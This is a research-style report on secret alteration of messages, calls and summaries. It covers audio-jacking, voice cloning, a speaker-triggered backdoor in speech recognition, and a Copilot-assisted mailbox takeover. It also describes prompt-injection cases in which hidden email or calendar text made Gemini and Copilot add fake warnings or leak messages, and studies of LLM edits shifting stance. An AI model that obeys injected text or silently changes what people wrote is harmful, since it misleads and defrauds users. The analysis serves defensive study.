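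Infected messaging apps exploit a gap between what a device displays and what it outputs, which researchers on electronic voting have argued about for years. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) discusses the claim that a malicious ballot-marking device, a computer that prints a voter's choices, could show the correct choices on its review screen and then print different ones.

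AI assistants put more software in this position. Knodel and colleagues discuss assistants from Apple, Samsung and Meta that can process text from encrypted conversations. They recommend running such assistants on the user's own device where possible, and leaving them off until the user turns them on. Their main concern is confidentiality, and running the assistant on the device makes sense for that. But it does little for integrity, since an assistant that runs entirely on Ana's phone can keep her sentence secret from everyone and still change it. Leaving assistants off by default probably protects her wording better, because fewer programs then handle it.

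Voting also offers a partial remedy, the Benaloh challenge, which Jamroga (2023) analyses in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge*. A device encrypts the voter's choice and must output the result before she decides whether to cast it or have it opened to check whether it contains what she entered. An opened vote is void, and she starts again.

Jamroga notes that the method could work wherever a sender doesn't trust the encryption device. Ana's app would encrypt her sentence, and she would then either send the encrypted message or open it on another device she trusts. The app would have to alter her sentence or leave it alone before it had any sign of which she would choose. This would catch edits at her end, but it wouldn't stop software on Ben's phone from changing what he reads.

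### Hash-chained logs

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a text. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash, called the head, depends on the whole history. If someone inserts "finally" into a message from March, every later hash changes.

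Many systems instead arrange the hashes in a tree, known as a Merkle tree. The number of hashes needed to check an entry then grows only with the logarithm of the log's length, so checking one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's phones each keep such a log of their conversation. If Ana and Ben read the heads of their logs to each other over a second channel and the heads match, every earlier message matches too. A single comparison can reveal reworded, inserted, deleted and reordered messages anywhere in the history.

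If Ana and Ben never compare log heads, the logs don't help, because an intermediary can keep one valid log for Ana and another for Ben. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) calls this a split-view or equivocation attack, in which a dishonest log operator shows the victim one history and everybody else another, each internally consistent.

Much of the research concerns Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In a split-view attack, a log shows different histories to different users. The usual remedy is gossip, in which users pass on the heads they have received. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) formally defines the attack and proves that its gossip protocol prevents it. According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), sending signed heads to an honest monitor is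 enough to detect a split view, although it doesn't establish that the entries are authentic.

*VCT* (2026) applies the idea to conversations with language models. A user's devices exchange their latest signed records over an encrypted channel, and if the records differ, the server has shown the devices different versions of the account. Because the devices belong to one person, they can derive their encryption key from that person's secrets. Ana and Ben, by contrast, would first have to check each other's keys, or the intermediary could rewrite the records as well as the messages.

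The software that compares the heads must also be free from tampering. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) assumes that participating clients don't remove or modify the gossip software or its data. Malware on Ben's phone could break that assumption and report a false match. Independent witnesses can help against a dishonest log operator or someone who has stolen the log's keys. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes that thousands of witnesses check and sign every entry. With more than 3,000 witnesses, up to 1,000 could conspire without being able to rewrite the history. But the witnesses would sign whatever text reached the log, including a sentence that Ana's assistant had already changed.

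Detection may also come late. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) has each participant record a hash of the last message received from every other participant. A mismatch shows two people saw different versions, but a third participant has to wait before deciding which of the others misbehaved. For Ana and Ben, a mismatch wouldn't show whether someone changed the message on the way or Ben edited his own copy afterwards.

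Comparing hashes can also flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. Adding a footer changes a message's hash, just as adding a reproach does, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the meaning changed. If Ben reads only a summary or a translation, the hashes of the original can match while the version he read is wrong.

### How much spot checks would find

To check what Ben actually read, he and Ana have to compare the words themselves, and they are unlikely to do that for every message. Suppose an intermediary alters a share p of their messages at random. Ana and Ben choose a share q at random and compare those word for word over a second channel. (The earlier calculation about staying hidden used p for something else, the chance that a single edit exposes the operation.)

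The probability that a given message is both altered and compared is pq, so the probability that it produces no discovery is 1 − pq. The chance of at least one discovery within n messages is therefore 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for 200 messages, using values of p and q that are illustrative, not measured.

| Share altered (p) | 1% compared | 5% compared | 20% compared | All compared |
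|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% | 4% | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 10% | 18% | 63% | 98% | almost 100% |

In the first row, comparing all 200 messages finds an alteration only 63% of the time because in the other 37% of cases the intermediary happens to alter none of them.

In the middle row, Ana and Ben would need about 3,470 messages to reach an even chance of discovering the alteration if they compared 1% of them, but only about 173 if they compared 20%. The average number of altered messages up to and including the first one caught is 1/q, whatever p is, which gives 100 messages at 1% and 5 at 20%. Checking one message in five could seriously disrupt a campaign of small edits, but if a criminal alters only one invoice, the chance of discovery is just q.

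*vVote* (2014), a paper on an Australian voting system, uses similar reasoning. If someone alters F votes and random checks cover a share r of all votes, the chance of missing every altered vote is (1 − r)^F. The paper then uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely an attack still is when the checks find nothing.

Ana and Ben can do the same. Say they start with a 10% suspicion that an intermediary is altering 2% of their messages. If they compare 20% of 200 messages and find nothing wrong, the suspicion should fall to just under 5%. If they compare only 1% and find nothing wrong, it should fall to about 9.6%, which is almost no reassurance.

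The formula assumes that people who compare two texts notice the difference. This seems reasonable for direct comparisons. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, altered votes on printed ballots and told participants to check the ballots against the list they had voted from. The participants made 4 errors in 1,440 contests. But they knew to look for changes and had a reliable list. If Ana's own writing assistant changed the sentence, the copy in her sent folder may match the one delivered, and she would have only her memory to check it against.

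A bigger problem is the assumption that alterations and checks are independent. Ana and Ben might compare 20% of their messages but mostly choose the ones about money and deadlines. An intermediary that learns this can alter only small talk. If they compare only 1% of the small talk, the chance of discovery falls from 55% back to 4%.

Jamroga reaches a similar conclusion about voting. If a voter always audits the device twice and then casts her vote, a dishonest device can behave correctly twice and cheat on the third attempt, so she has to choose at random when to audit and when to vote. Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague had argued that voters have no simple rational strategy at all. Jamroga disputes this and shows that simple random strategies can work well enough, particularly if the voter commits to a rate of checking and the device has to respond to it.

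Random checks can also deter an intermediary that weighs its risks. Suppose it handles one message, and let q be the chance that the message is checked, S its gain from an unnoticed alteration, and F its loss if caught. Cheating is profitable only if (1 − q)S is greater than qF, which means q is below S/(S + F). If the loss is nine times the gain, comparing 10% of messages is enough to make cheating unprofitable. An anonymous thief who plans to disappear after one payment would lose little if caught, so Ana and Ben would have to check almost every payment.

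The second channel may also be compromised. If the intermediary can alter their text messages as well as their email, checking one against the other will always produce a match. If there is a 30% chance that it controls both, the chance of discovery falls from the table's 55% to about 39%, and no number of checks can raise it above 70%. A different kind of channel, such as a meeting, helps more than extra checks over the same one.

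The formula can also be too pessimistic, since people don't choose which messages to check entirely at random. A strange request for five years of records is more likely to prompt a phone call than a routine message, which raises q for the messages that matter. An added "finally" probably wouldn't make a call more likely.

Even if Ana and Ben find a discrepancy, they may not suspect an intermediary. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) notes that a voter who sees a wrong choice on a printed ballot will probably assume she made a mistake and ask for a new one. Such requests would alert officials to a problem only if they rose above their usual rate. Ana and Ben have no usual rate of discrepancies to compare with, and may blame a draft sent by mistake or a faulty app.

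One confirmed alteration also casts doubt on everything else in the record. For elections, *There is no Reliable Way to Detect Hacked Ballot-Marking Devices* (2019) concludes that the only remedy is to vote again, because nobody can reconstruct the right result from untrustworthy paper. Ana and Ben are better off if her sent folder is intact, because they can go through the old messages together and find out which of their quarrels came from altered messages.

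## Laboratory demonstrations of interception and rewriting

If an email seems odd, Ana and Ben will probably check it by phone. Chenta Lee, a security researcher at IBM, has shown that software can alter a phone call too. His program is a proof of concept, an attack that someone builds to test whether it can work, usually in a setting they control.

### A false account number in a live call

Lee, in *Audio-jacking*, describes a program that sits between two callers and replaces any bank account number that one of them gives the other. Axios' *IBM researchers use AI voices to hijack phone calls* (2024) covered the work in February of that year. The program handles one sentence at a time:

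1. Speech recognition turns the sentence into text.
2. A language model checks whether the speaker is giving an account number.
3. If not, the program plays the original recording of the sentence to the other caller.
4. If so, the model puts in the attacker's number, and a clone of the speaker's voice reads out the new sentence.

In the demonstration, one caller gives the account number as 1-2-3-4-5-6 and the other hears "1-2-hack". Almost everything else is the speaker's real voice, and Lee thinks this makes the fraud harder to spot than a call faked from start to finish. If the listener asks "Could you repeat it?", the model can use the context to identify "it" as the account number. Lee spent most of his time capturing the sound and feeding it to the models. Getting a program to understand the sentence used to be the hard part, but it had become easy.

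The program needed a few extra seconds to make a substitution because the language model and the synthetic voice ran on remote servers. To cover the delay, it used the cloned voice to ask for a second to look up the number, which the real caller never said. Lee expected faster local hardware to remove the delay. He says three seconds of someone's speech are enough to clone a voice, but a clone that misses the speaker's tone or pace will stand out from the real sentences around it.

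An attacker also has to get into the call. Lee suggests using malware on a phone, compromising an internet calling service, or ringing both people and connecting them. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, demonstrated a route that requires no malware. They aimed radio signals at household devices and recovered sound from what the electronics sent back. In the laboratory they recovered intelligible speech from headphones up to 30 metres away, and in a case study they eavesdropped on and manipulated landline conversations. The attacker needs radio equipment, has to be fairly close and must know the model of the device, so the method threatens a few chosen people at most.

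Lee advises callers to paraphrase and repeat anything important, which would probably defeat his own program. The program only changes numbers that people give as their own, so if Ben reads back "1-2-hack", Ana hears it and can tell that something is wrong. But reading a number back over the same line is a weaker check than it seems, because a more sophisticated program would restore Ana's number in Ben's sentence before she heard it, just as an intermediary in email has to restore her wording when Ben quotes it.

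Lee writes that the callers did not realise what was happening. But he describes only one staged conversation, about an account that didn't exist, and doesn't say how many calls, listeners or failures there were.

### Faster voices, but the same words

Voice conversion takes the words of a live speaker and puts them in someone else's voice. *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing* (Alobera, López and Lasa) describes how the security company NCC Group uses it in "vishing", or phishing by phone. The company trained a model in a few hours on minutes of public recordings, and a laptop with a modest graphics card was enough. A consultant then called the target's colleagues in the target's voice, from what looked like the target's number.

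NCC Group has used faked voices to impersonate people on calls to real organisations that hired it to test their security. Alobera and colleagues report that staff gave away confidential information, reset passwords and changed email addresses. This is better evidence than a staged call, although NCC Group sells such tests and the paper doesn't say how many attempts failed. However, it is evidence about impersonation, because the consultant was one of the two people on the call and didn't alter a conversation between two others. Alobera and colleagues also hadn't found a live system that could fake voice and video together to the same standard.

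Since then, researchers have cut the delay in voice conversion to well under a second. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports an end-to-end delay of 77 milliseconds. *MeanVC* (2025) reports about 212 milliseconds on a single processor core, including 160 to collect enough speech to convert. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a system that processes speech in 20-millisecond pieces, and at its reported speed a server processor needs little more than one millisecond for each piece. That figure excludes network delay.

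A program still can't rewrite a call in 20 milliseconds. These systems change only the speaker's voice and keep the words. To alter Ana's meaning, a program has to hear enough of the sentence to understand it, and the important word may come last. Faster voice conversion can speed up speaking the substitute, but it doesn't shorten the wait before it. Lee's program would still have to hold back each sentence until the language model had processed it.

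### One word in a voice message

If Ana sends Ben a voice message, the intermediary may have minutes to edit it. In *Detecting the Undetectable*, Huang, Kuo and colleagues (2025) studied edits that change a single word or name in a recording. They used a language model to choose a replacement that changed the sentence's meaning, such as the word's opposite. They then made two kinds of fake, one by pasting a synthetic word into the recording and the other by using a speech model to fill the gap based on the sound on either side.

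Seventeen listeners each rated 60 clips on a five-point scale, from certainly edited to certainly real. The clips were 20 genuine recordings and the two fakes of each. Listeners found the filled-in edits harder to detect than the pasted ones. They knew that some clips were fake and could play each one twice, so Ben would probably do worse with a message he had no reason to suspect, although knowing how Ana talks might help him.

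Software did much better than people in that study, but the researchers had trained it on the same kinds of edit. *PartialEdit* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors trained on an older collection of fakes failed on speech from newer editing models. In the PartialEdit recordings, an editing model had replaced one word and left the rest of the original in place. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that a more recent detector caught 31.0% of one model's edits in these recordings and 36.6% of another's.

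The detector's success depended heavily on how much of the clip was false. It caught 92.8% of the fakes when the edit took up at least half the clip and 2.4% when it took up less than a tenth. If Ana takes half a second to say "finally" in a ten-second message, the word is 5% of the clip. The detector also rated many of the fakes it missed as almost certainly real, with half of them scoring 0.004 or less on a scale where 1 means certainly fake. If Ben's messaging app used such a detector, it would probably mark Ana's altered message as genuine.

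The same detector caught every fake when the whole file had passed through the editing model's codec, which compresses and rebuilds sound. The detector seems to detect traces of the software more easily than the changed word, so it is little help if the intermediary leaves most of Ana's recording unaltered.

Ben may read a transcript instead of listening to the recording, since many apps offer one. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes tampering with speech recognition software so that it mistranscribes one person. In one experiment, the researchers trained the software to keep most of that speaker's words but reverse the meaning, for example by changing "didn't" to "did". In another, the software inserted a request to transfer $5,000 into the transcript, which then went to an AI agent able to make payments. Because that speaker's voice triggers the change, an engineer who tests the software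 with other voices could easily miss it. The recording stays intact, so Ben can find the error by playing it.

### A mailbox assistant in the wrong hands

In August 2026 the security company Barracuda published a test of what an attacker can do with an AI assistant after taking over an employee's mailbox. The test was part of the research the company released for the Black Hat security conference (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes how its testers used Microsoft's Copilot, though the company says other assistants would have worked as well.

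The testers first had Copilot create a rule that moved sign-in warnings to the deleted items, so the employee wouldn't see them. Copilot then helped them find out who ran the company and which conversations were under way. It drafted an email to the chief executive in the employee's style, drawing on an existing thread between the two. A link in the email gave the testers control of the chief executive's account.

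Copilot found a payment of $247,500 awaiting final approval. It wrote to the finance team in the chief executive's tone and asked them to change the account details. An email rule diverted the finance team's replies to the testers, who could answer any questions themselves. Copilot also helped find and delete the evidence.

The testers fabricated these messages rather than altering real ones written by the employee or the chief executive, so a phone call to the chief executive would have exposed the fraud.

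The test is still relevant to secret alteration, because an intermediary needs to know which changes will matter to two people. The testers got that knowledge from the mailbox by asking for it. They also diverted the replies so that the chief executive and the finance team did not see the same conversation, although they only had to do this until the money had moved. The email passed every authentication check because it came from the chief executive's real account.

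Barracuda ran the test itself, and it sells products that detect this kind of attack. In its account the finance team pays, but Barracuda calls the exercise a simulation and gives no figures on how often real employees would do the same. It concludes that the attack is not fundamentally new and that the assistant mainly makes it faster and easier.

### Summaries that mislead while the email stays intact

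An attacker can change what someone reads without controlling either mailbox. In prompt injection, the attacker places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system treats it as an instruction. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) reports a case in which the recipient of a normal-looking email asked Google's assistant Gemini to summarize it. The summary ended with a warning, apparently from Google, that the recipient's password had been stolen and that they should call a certain number. The warning did not appear in the visible email.

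In March 2026, the security company Permiso published *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, which describes a similar flaw it found in Copilot and compares three places where users can ask for a summary. The summary button in Outlook refused an obvious attempt but became less predictable when the email was longer and more natural. The chat pane beside the message was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text added. In some tests, Copilot also fetched recent internal messages and put them into the attacker's link, so clicking it could have sent those messages outside the company.

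Both of those attacks added a false alarm, while FireTail's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a change to existing content. The recipient's calendar showed an invitation titled "Meeting", which Gemini read out as "Meeting. It is optional." The researchers also got Gemini to give a false organiser and a false link, and the recipient didn't have to accept the invitation first. A person who relied on the assistant might skip a meeting they were expected at, and the calendar entry would look normal.

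In all three cases the attacker had written the email or invitation, and nobody changed a message from Ana. A hostile email might be able to distort a summary that also covers her messages. This is plausible because Copilot mixed an attacker's email with internal chats, but Permiso didn't test it. Permiso also argues that people trust a summary more than the email it summarizes, which seems right, but it didn't test that on readers either.

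According to Permiso, Microsoft received the report on 23 January 2026, reproduced the problem within five days and finished repairing all affected Copilot products on 11 March, 47 days after receiving the report. Microsoft's official notice, *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), confirms that a malicious email could make Copilot display "authoritative‑looking phishing messages". It rates the possible loss of confidentiality as major and the loss of integrity as limited. For Ben, the loss of integrity would matter more, because he has read something false.

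In July 2026 Microsoft also announced a filter that looks for prompt injection in incoming email. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), the filter automatically quarantines messages it classifies as malicious with high confidence, and it is available on certain business plans. Microsoft revised the filter's timetable in September.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published a month before Figueroa's report, lists classifiers that look for malicious instructions, reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, removal of suspicious links, requests for confirmation before risky actions, and notices to users when something has been blocked. Figueroa wrote that the technique still worked despite Google's published mitigations. Android Authority reports that Google later said it keeps adding to its collection of malicious prompts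 and training its models against them. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* adds that Google had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

Google, however, regarded the flaw that FireTail found as a form of social engineering, which users have to guard against themselves, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. That is hard to accept in the calendar case, because users can't guard against words that their calendar doesn't show.

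Removing suspicious links wouldn't have stopped the false phone number or the optional meeting. Filters for malicious instructions may stop more, but they don't check whether a summary is accurate, and summaries can be wrong even without an attacker. Figueroa recommends deleting text that a human reader can't see before the model reads the email. This seems the most direct fix, because the assistant and the reader would then at least start from the same message.

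### Imitating someone in particular

Alobera and colleagues took public recordings of senior staff from company blogs and social media, and say that about five minutes of speech can be enough for a realistic voice clone. People who speak in public for their employer are therefore easier targets than Ana, who may never have posted a video. The cloned voice wasn't enough by itself, so a specialist also studied the rhythm of the target's speech and the company's internal procedures, and prepared scripts to keep the call on track.

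Barracuda got both style and context from the mailbox. But it didn't send some employees the imitation and others a plainly written request with the same facts, so the test can't show how much the style contributed. A finance team that receives an email from the chief executive's real address, naming a real payment, might comply even if the tone is slightly wrong.

Altering Ana's messages is easier in this respect, because most of the words are already hers and "finally" is too common to sound like someone else's. Judging the effect on Ben is harder. Ana's public profile might reveal where she works and what she likes, but it probably won't reveal whether Ben is sensitive about deadlines. The mailbox is a better source for that, though an incomplete one.

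### From one success to hundreds

A single success proves that an attack is possible but gives little information about how often it works. After one success in one attempt, the lower 95% confidence limit for the success rate is 5%, so the attack could still fail 19 times out of 20. After n successes without a failure, the limit is 0.05^(1/n), which is 86% for 20 attempts and 99% for about 300. These limits assume that researchers report every attempt, but a published demonstration is often the version that finally worked.

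A campaign of small edits needs a far higher success rate. To have a 90% chance of getting 200 altered messages past Ana and Ben, an intermediary needs each one to succeed about 99.95% of the time. Researchers would have to observe roughly 5,700 successes in a row to establish that rate with the same confidence, and Lee reports one conversation. A fraudster can succeed with a much lower rate, because one successful payment may make up for many failures.

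The attempts also wouldn't be independent, because once Ben has noticed one odd phrase from Ana, he may read the next message more carefully or ring her. In a short demonstration he has no time to become suspicious, and the participants may have no shared history to check a message against. A realistic test would require months of secretly altering messages between people who know each other. Researchers could hardly do that with informed consent, because asking Ana and Ben for permission would make both start checking.

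## Measurements of how language models change meaning when they edit

Suppose Ana and Ben compare their copies and find "finally" in his but not in hers. They still can't conclude that somebody tampered with the message. If Ben reads his mail through an assistant that tidies or condenses it, the assistant may have added the word while doing that. When ordinary editing already shifts the meaning of messages, a deliberate shift of the same size doesn't stand out. Four studies from 2026 give some idea of how much ordinary editing changes, and therefore how suspicious Ana and Ben should be.

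### Posts that change sides

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models short human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models had two tasks, improving Twitter posts and turning single-sentence arguments into posts, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. But one of the three wordings of the improvement task included a request for a "more engaging" post, which invites more than a light edit.

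The researchers used five classifiers to score each text's stance, meaning its position for or against something. Each classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers that represents its content, then checks whether the list is closer to the average for texts that people had labelled "in favor" or for those labelled "against". A weighted average of the five results gives a score between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor). Together, the classifiers correctly identified the stance of about 87% of the human-written Twitter posts. The bias of an edit is the text's score after the edit minus its score before.

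Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, pushed posts towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and towards "against" on atheism. Most of the other models showed similar patterns. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models to write a statement on each topic, and found a moderate correlation of .41 between the opinion in the statement and the bias in the edits, which would account for about 17% of the variation. The link did not hold on atheism, where the models wrote favourable statements but edited posts towards "against". Asking an assistant for its opinion is therefore a poor way to predict how it will edit someone's messages.

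Some of the measured bias may come from tone. Gemma's edits moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which is hard to explain as a political leaning. If models write more cheerfully than people and the classifiers score cheerful posts as favourable, edits would appear to favour both candidates. This might also explain the exception, since many of the posts against atheism are expressions of faith. The scores do respond to politics, because the bias moved in the expected direction when the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views. But this check doesn't show what score would mean no bias, and no human readers scored the posts.

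The main analysis excludes posts that switched sides after editing, because a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their view. A secret intermediary doesn't ask Ana for approval, so the excluded posts matter more here. In one of them, the author mocked a warning about cracking ice and tagged it as a climate hoax. Ministral 3 8B missed the sarcasm and produced an earnest warning about Arctic ice with the tag "#ClimateAction". The score rose from 0.21 to 0.97.

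Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that scored as favourable, but it reversed only 0.4% of the favourable posts. GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model in the study, reversed 19% and 0.9%, respectively.

At these rates, honest editing can hide tampering. Suppose a tampering intermediary would certainly reverse the post's position. If the honest alternative is Gemma, a reversal from against feminism to in favour is only about 1.6 times as likely with tampering as without it, which is very weak evidence of tampering. A reversal the other way is about 240 times as likely. An intermediary is therefore least likely to be caught when it pushes in the same direction as the ordinary software's errors. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which is more faithful, the ratios are about 5 and 110, so tampering in favour of feminism would be easier to notice. More faithful editing software would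 help people detect such tampering even if nobody designed it for that.

### One instruction in X's "Explain this post"

The company that runs an assistant can also change the assistant's bias without modifying the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter) that uses the language model Grok to add background to a post. X had published the instructions it gives Grok, so the researchers could reproduce the feature through the model's public interface.

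One study used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok wrote three explanatory claims for each post, and repeated this five times, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then sorted the claims by stance. When the post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When it was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same posts, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

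The researchers then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. One told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid of unpopular opinions.) Including this guideline raised the gap in support by about 20 points. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant, although with only 78 posts, a small bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

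The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and a reader would have trouble predicting which side it favours. Whoever wrote it may not have known either. The researchers could find its effect only because X had published the text, which let them test the feature with and without each line. Ben can't do this with an assistant whose instructions are secret, but he could still give it matched messages and compare the results.

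The audit covers only posts from 2016 on one topic. The mediation it studies is also mild, because the explanation appears alongside the original post and readers can compare the two. The audit doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

### How repeated edits add up

Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out the effect of a shift of only a few hundredths in a stance score when people keep responding to each other's edited opinions. The model extends one of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

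Each person begins with an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, they combine that first opinion with a weighted average of what other people seem to think:

new opinion = λ × first opinion + (1 − λ) × average of f(others' current opinions)

The number λ is a person's stubbornness, or how much weight they keep putting on their first opinion. The function f is the AI's edit, which turns the opinion x that a person holds into the opinion others read. Without an AI, f(x) = x.

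Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 with a stubbornness of 0.1, and the edit is f(x) = 0.9x + 0.1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55. In the first round, everyone's opinion becomes 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.545. The AI then edits 0.545 into about 0.59, and everyone moves to about 0.58 in the second round and 0.61 in the third.

The opinions stop moving when a round no longer changes them, so the final value x satisfies

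x = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9x + 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.81x

which gives x = 0.14/0.19, or about 0.74. The total shift is 0.24, roughly 4.7 times the 0.05 that one edit adds. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" who never changes their mind. In this example the neighbour's opinion is 1, and everybody gives it a weight of 0.09 in every round.

Stubborn people limit the effect. The table repeats the calculation with the same edit and different values of λ.

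| Stubbornness (λ) | Final opinion | Total shift compared with one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 4.7 times |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.9 times |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.4 times |

With this edit, the total exceeds a single edit only if λ is below about 0.47. In general, the ratio of the total to a single edit is (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), where m is the number that multiplies x in the edit, here 0.9. This formula holds when everyone is equally stubborn and each person's total influence on others equals the total influence others have on them.

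Two colleagues such as Ana and Ben also meet those conditions if each responds only to the other. If both start undecided about keeping a supplier, both would end at 0.74, and each would believe that the other had gradually won them over. If the intermediary edits only what Ben reads, he ends at about 0.67 and Ana at about 0.65. Ana reads Ben's messages unaltered, but she moves almost as far as he does because his real opinion has changed.

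The edits also become smaller as the opinions move. At 0.74 the same function adds less than 0.03, about half of what it added at the start. If Ana and Ben compare copies only late, they will find smaller changes than those that caused most of the shift.

To test less idealised cases, the researchers simulated the process on real networks of social media accounts. The main network, from Twitter, had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. They estimated f from Gemma's actual edits and assumed that a fixed share of users, usually 60%, had all their posts edited. The average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of Gemma's bias, by up to 8.9 times the average one-off effect of the edits. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one.

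The study used real connections, but the researchers drew the opinions at random around 0.25 and 0.75, chose the levels of stubbornness themselves and ran 100 rounds. The ratio of 8.9 is the highest across the settings they tried, and a ratio can be large because the one-off effect is small. Other researchers have tested the original Friedkin–Johnsen model on people, but this study didn't do the same for the version with AI edits.

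Nobody in the model can object, which is probably its biggest omission for Ana and Ben. If Ben writes "I'm glad you've come round to keeping them", Ana may answer that she hasn't. The calculation shows how far small edits could shift the views of two people who take each other's words at face value. It also provides a mechanism by which small harms could accumulate, which was missing from the sabotage scenario. It doesn't show how often real conversations work that way.

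### From a stance to an argument and back

An AI system can write a message for the sender and also read it for the recipient. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the sender's position reaches the recipient in *Stance Drift*. They gave a language model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument for that stance. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and chose which of the five stances the argument expressed.

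The researchers did this 100 times for every stance on 112 propositions, with nine models. The preservation rate is the share of cases in which the second stance matches the first, and random choice would give 0.2. With the default instructions, GPT-4.1 had the highest rate at 0.686. GPT-5.4 had 0.593, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, had 0.438.

Most failures turned a moderate position into an extreme one. GPT-5.4 preserved "Agree strongly" and "Disagree strongly" at least 98% of the time, but preserved "Agree" only 15% of the time, "Disagree" 14% and "Neutral" 70%. It completely reversed the stance in only 1.8% of all cases, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

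The preservation rate counts a change from "Agree" to "Agree strongly" as a failure, just like a change to "Disagree". If an answer only has to stay on its original side, and "Neutral" still has to stay neutral, GPT-5.4's rate rises from 59% to about 92%. Whether the stricter measure is fair depends on the message. Only the side matters in a vote, but the strength of a preference can matter when people make plans. If Ana mildly prefers Thursday and Ben reads that she insists on it, he may cancel something for her and resent it.

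Liu and colleagues tried several remedies. Giving GPT-4o-mini examples, shuffling the answer options and telling it to check its work hardly helped. The best result came from telling GPT-5.4 to review its work as an impartial third party and letting it reason for longer, which raised the rate to 0.775. About half of the remaining errors were exaggerations. The extra reasoning also made "Neutral" survive less often than before.

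A model did both the writing and the reading, so these rates alone can't show which step failed. The researchers therefore asked nine people to read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". For all 20 arguments meant to express "Agree", the majority of readers chose "Disagree", so the writing had failed. Most people judged the arguments written for "Disagree" to be moderate, but the model judged them to be extreme, so the reading had failed in those cases. Individual readers matched the majority verdict 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47% of the time. The human figure is slightly inflated because each reader's own vote counted towards the majority, and the comparison covers only one proposition.

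The task was also harder than editing because the model had only a label to work from, and a paragraph that argues for a position easily sounds more committed than a person who ticks "Agree". If Ana had written the message herself, the model could have kept her hedges. The reading half is closer to everyday use. When Ben asks an assistant whether Ana minds moving the meeting, the assistant has to judge how strongly she feels from what she wrote, and on this evidence it may well exaggerate.

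### Asking only for corrected grammar

Correcting grammar is probably the most harmless task people give language models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after feedback from an expert. Three language models received the same first drafts and feedback, so that their edits could be compared with the students' own. The models were given five kinds of instruction, including one to fix only surface errors and one to make only the necessary edits.

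In one published example, a student concluded that since the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The reason now favors the cars, so it no longer supports the conclusion. But the sentence is fluent and grammatical, and a hurried reader could easily accept it.

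Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed conclusions in this way even when asked only for minimal or grammatical edits. Their evidence for the grammar edits is mainly examples. For the minimal edits, they report that the models' versions had 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts. Students revising their own work typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

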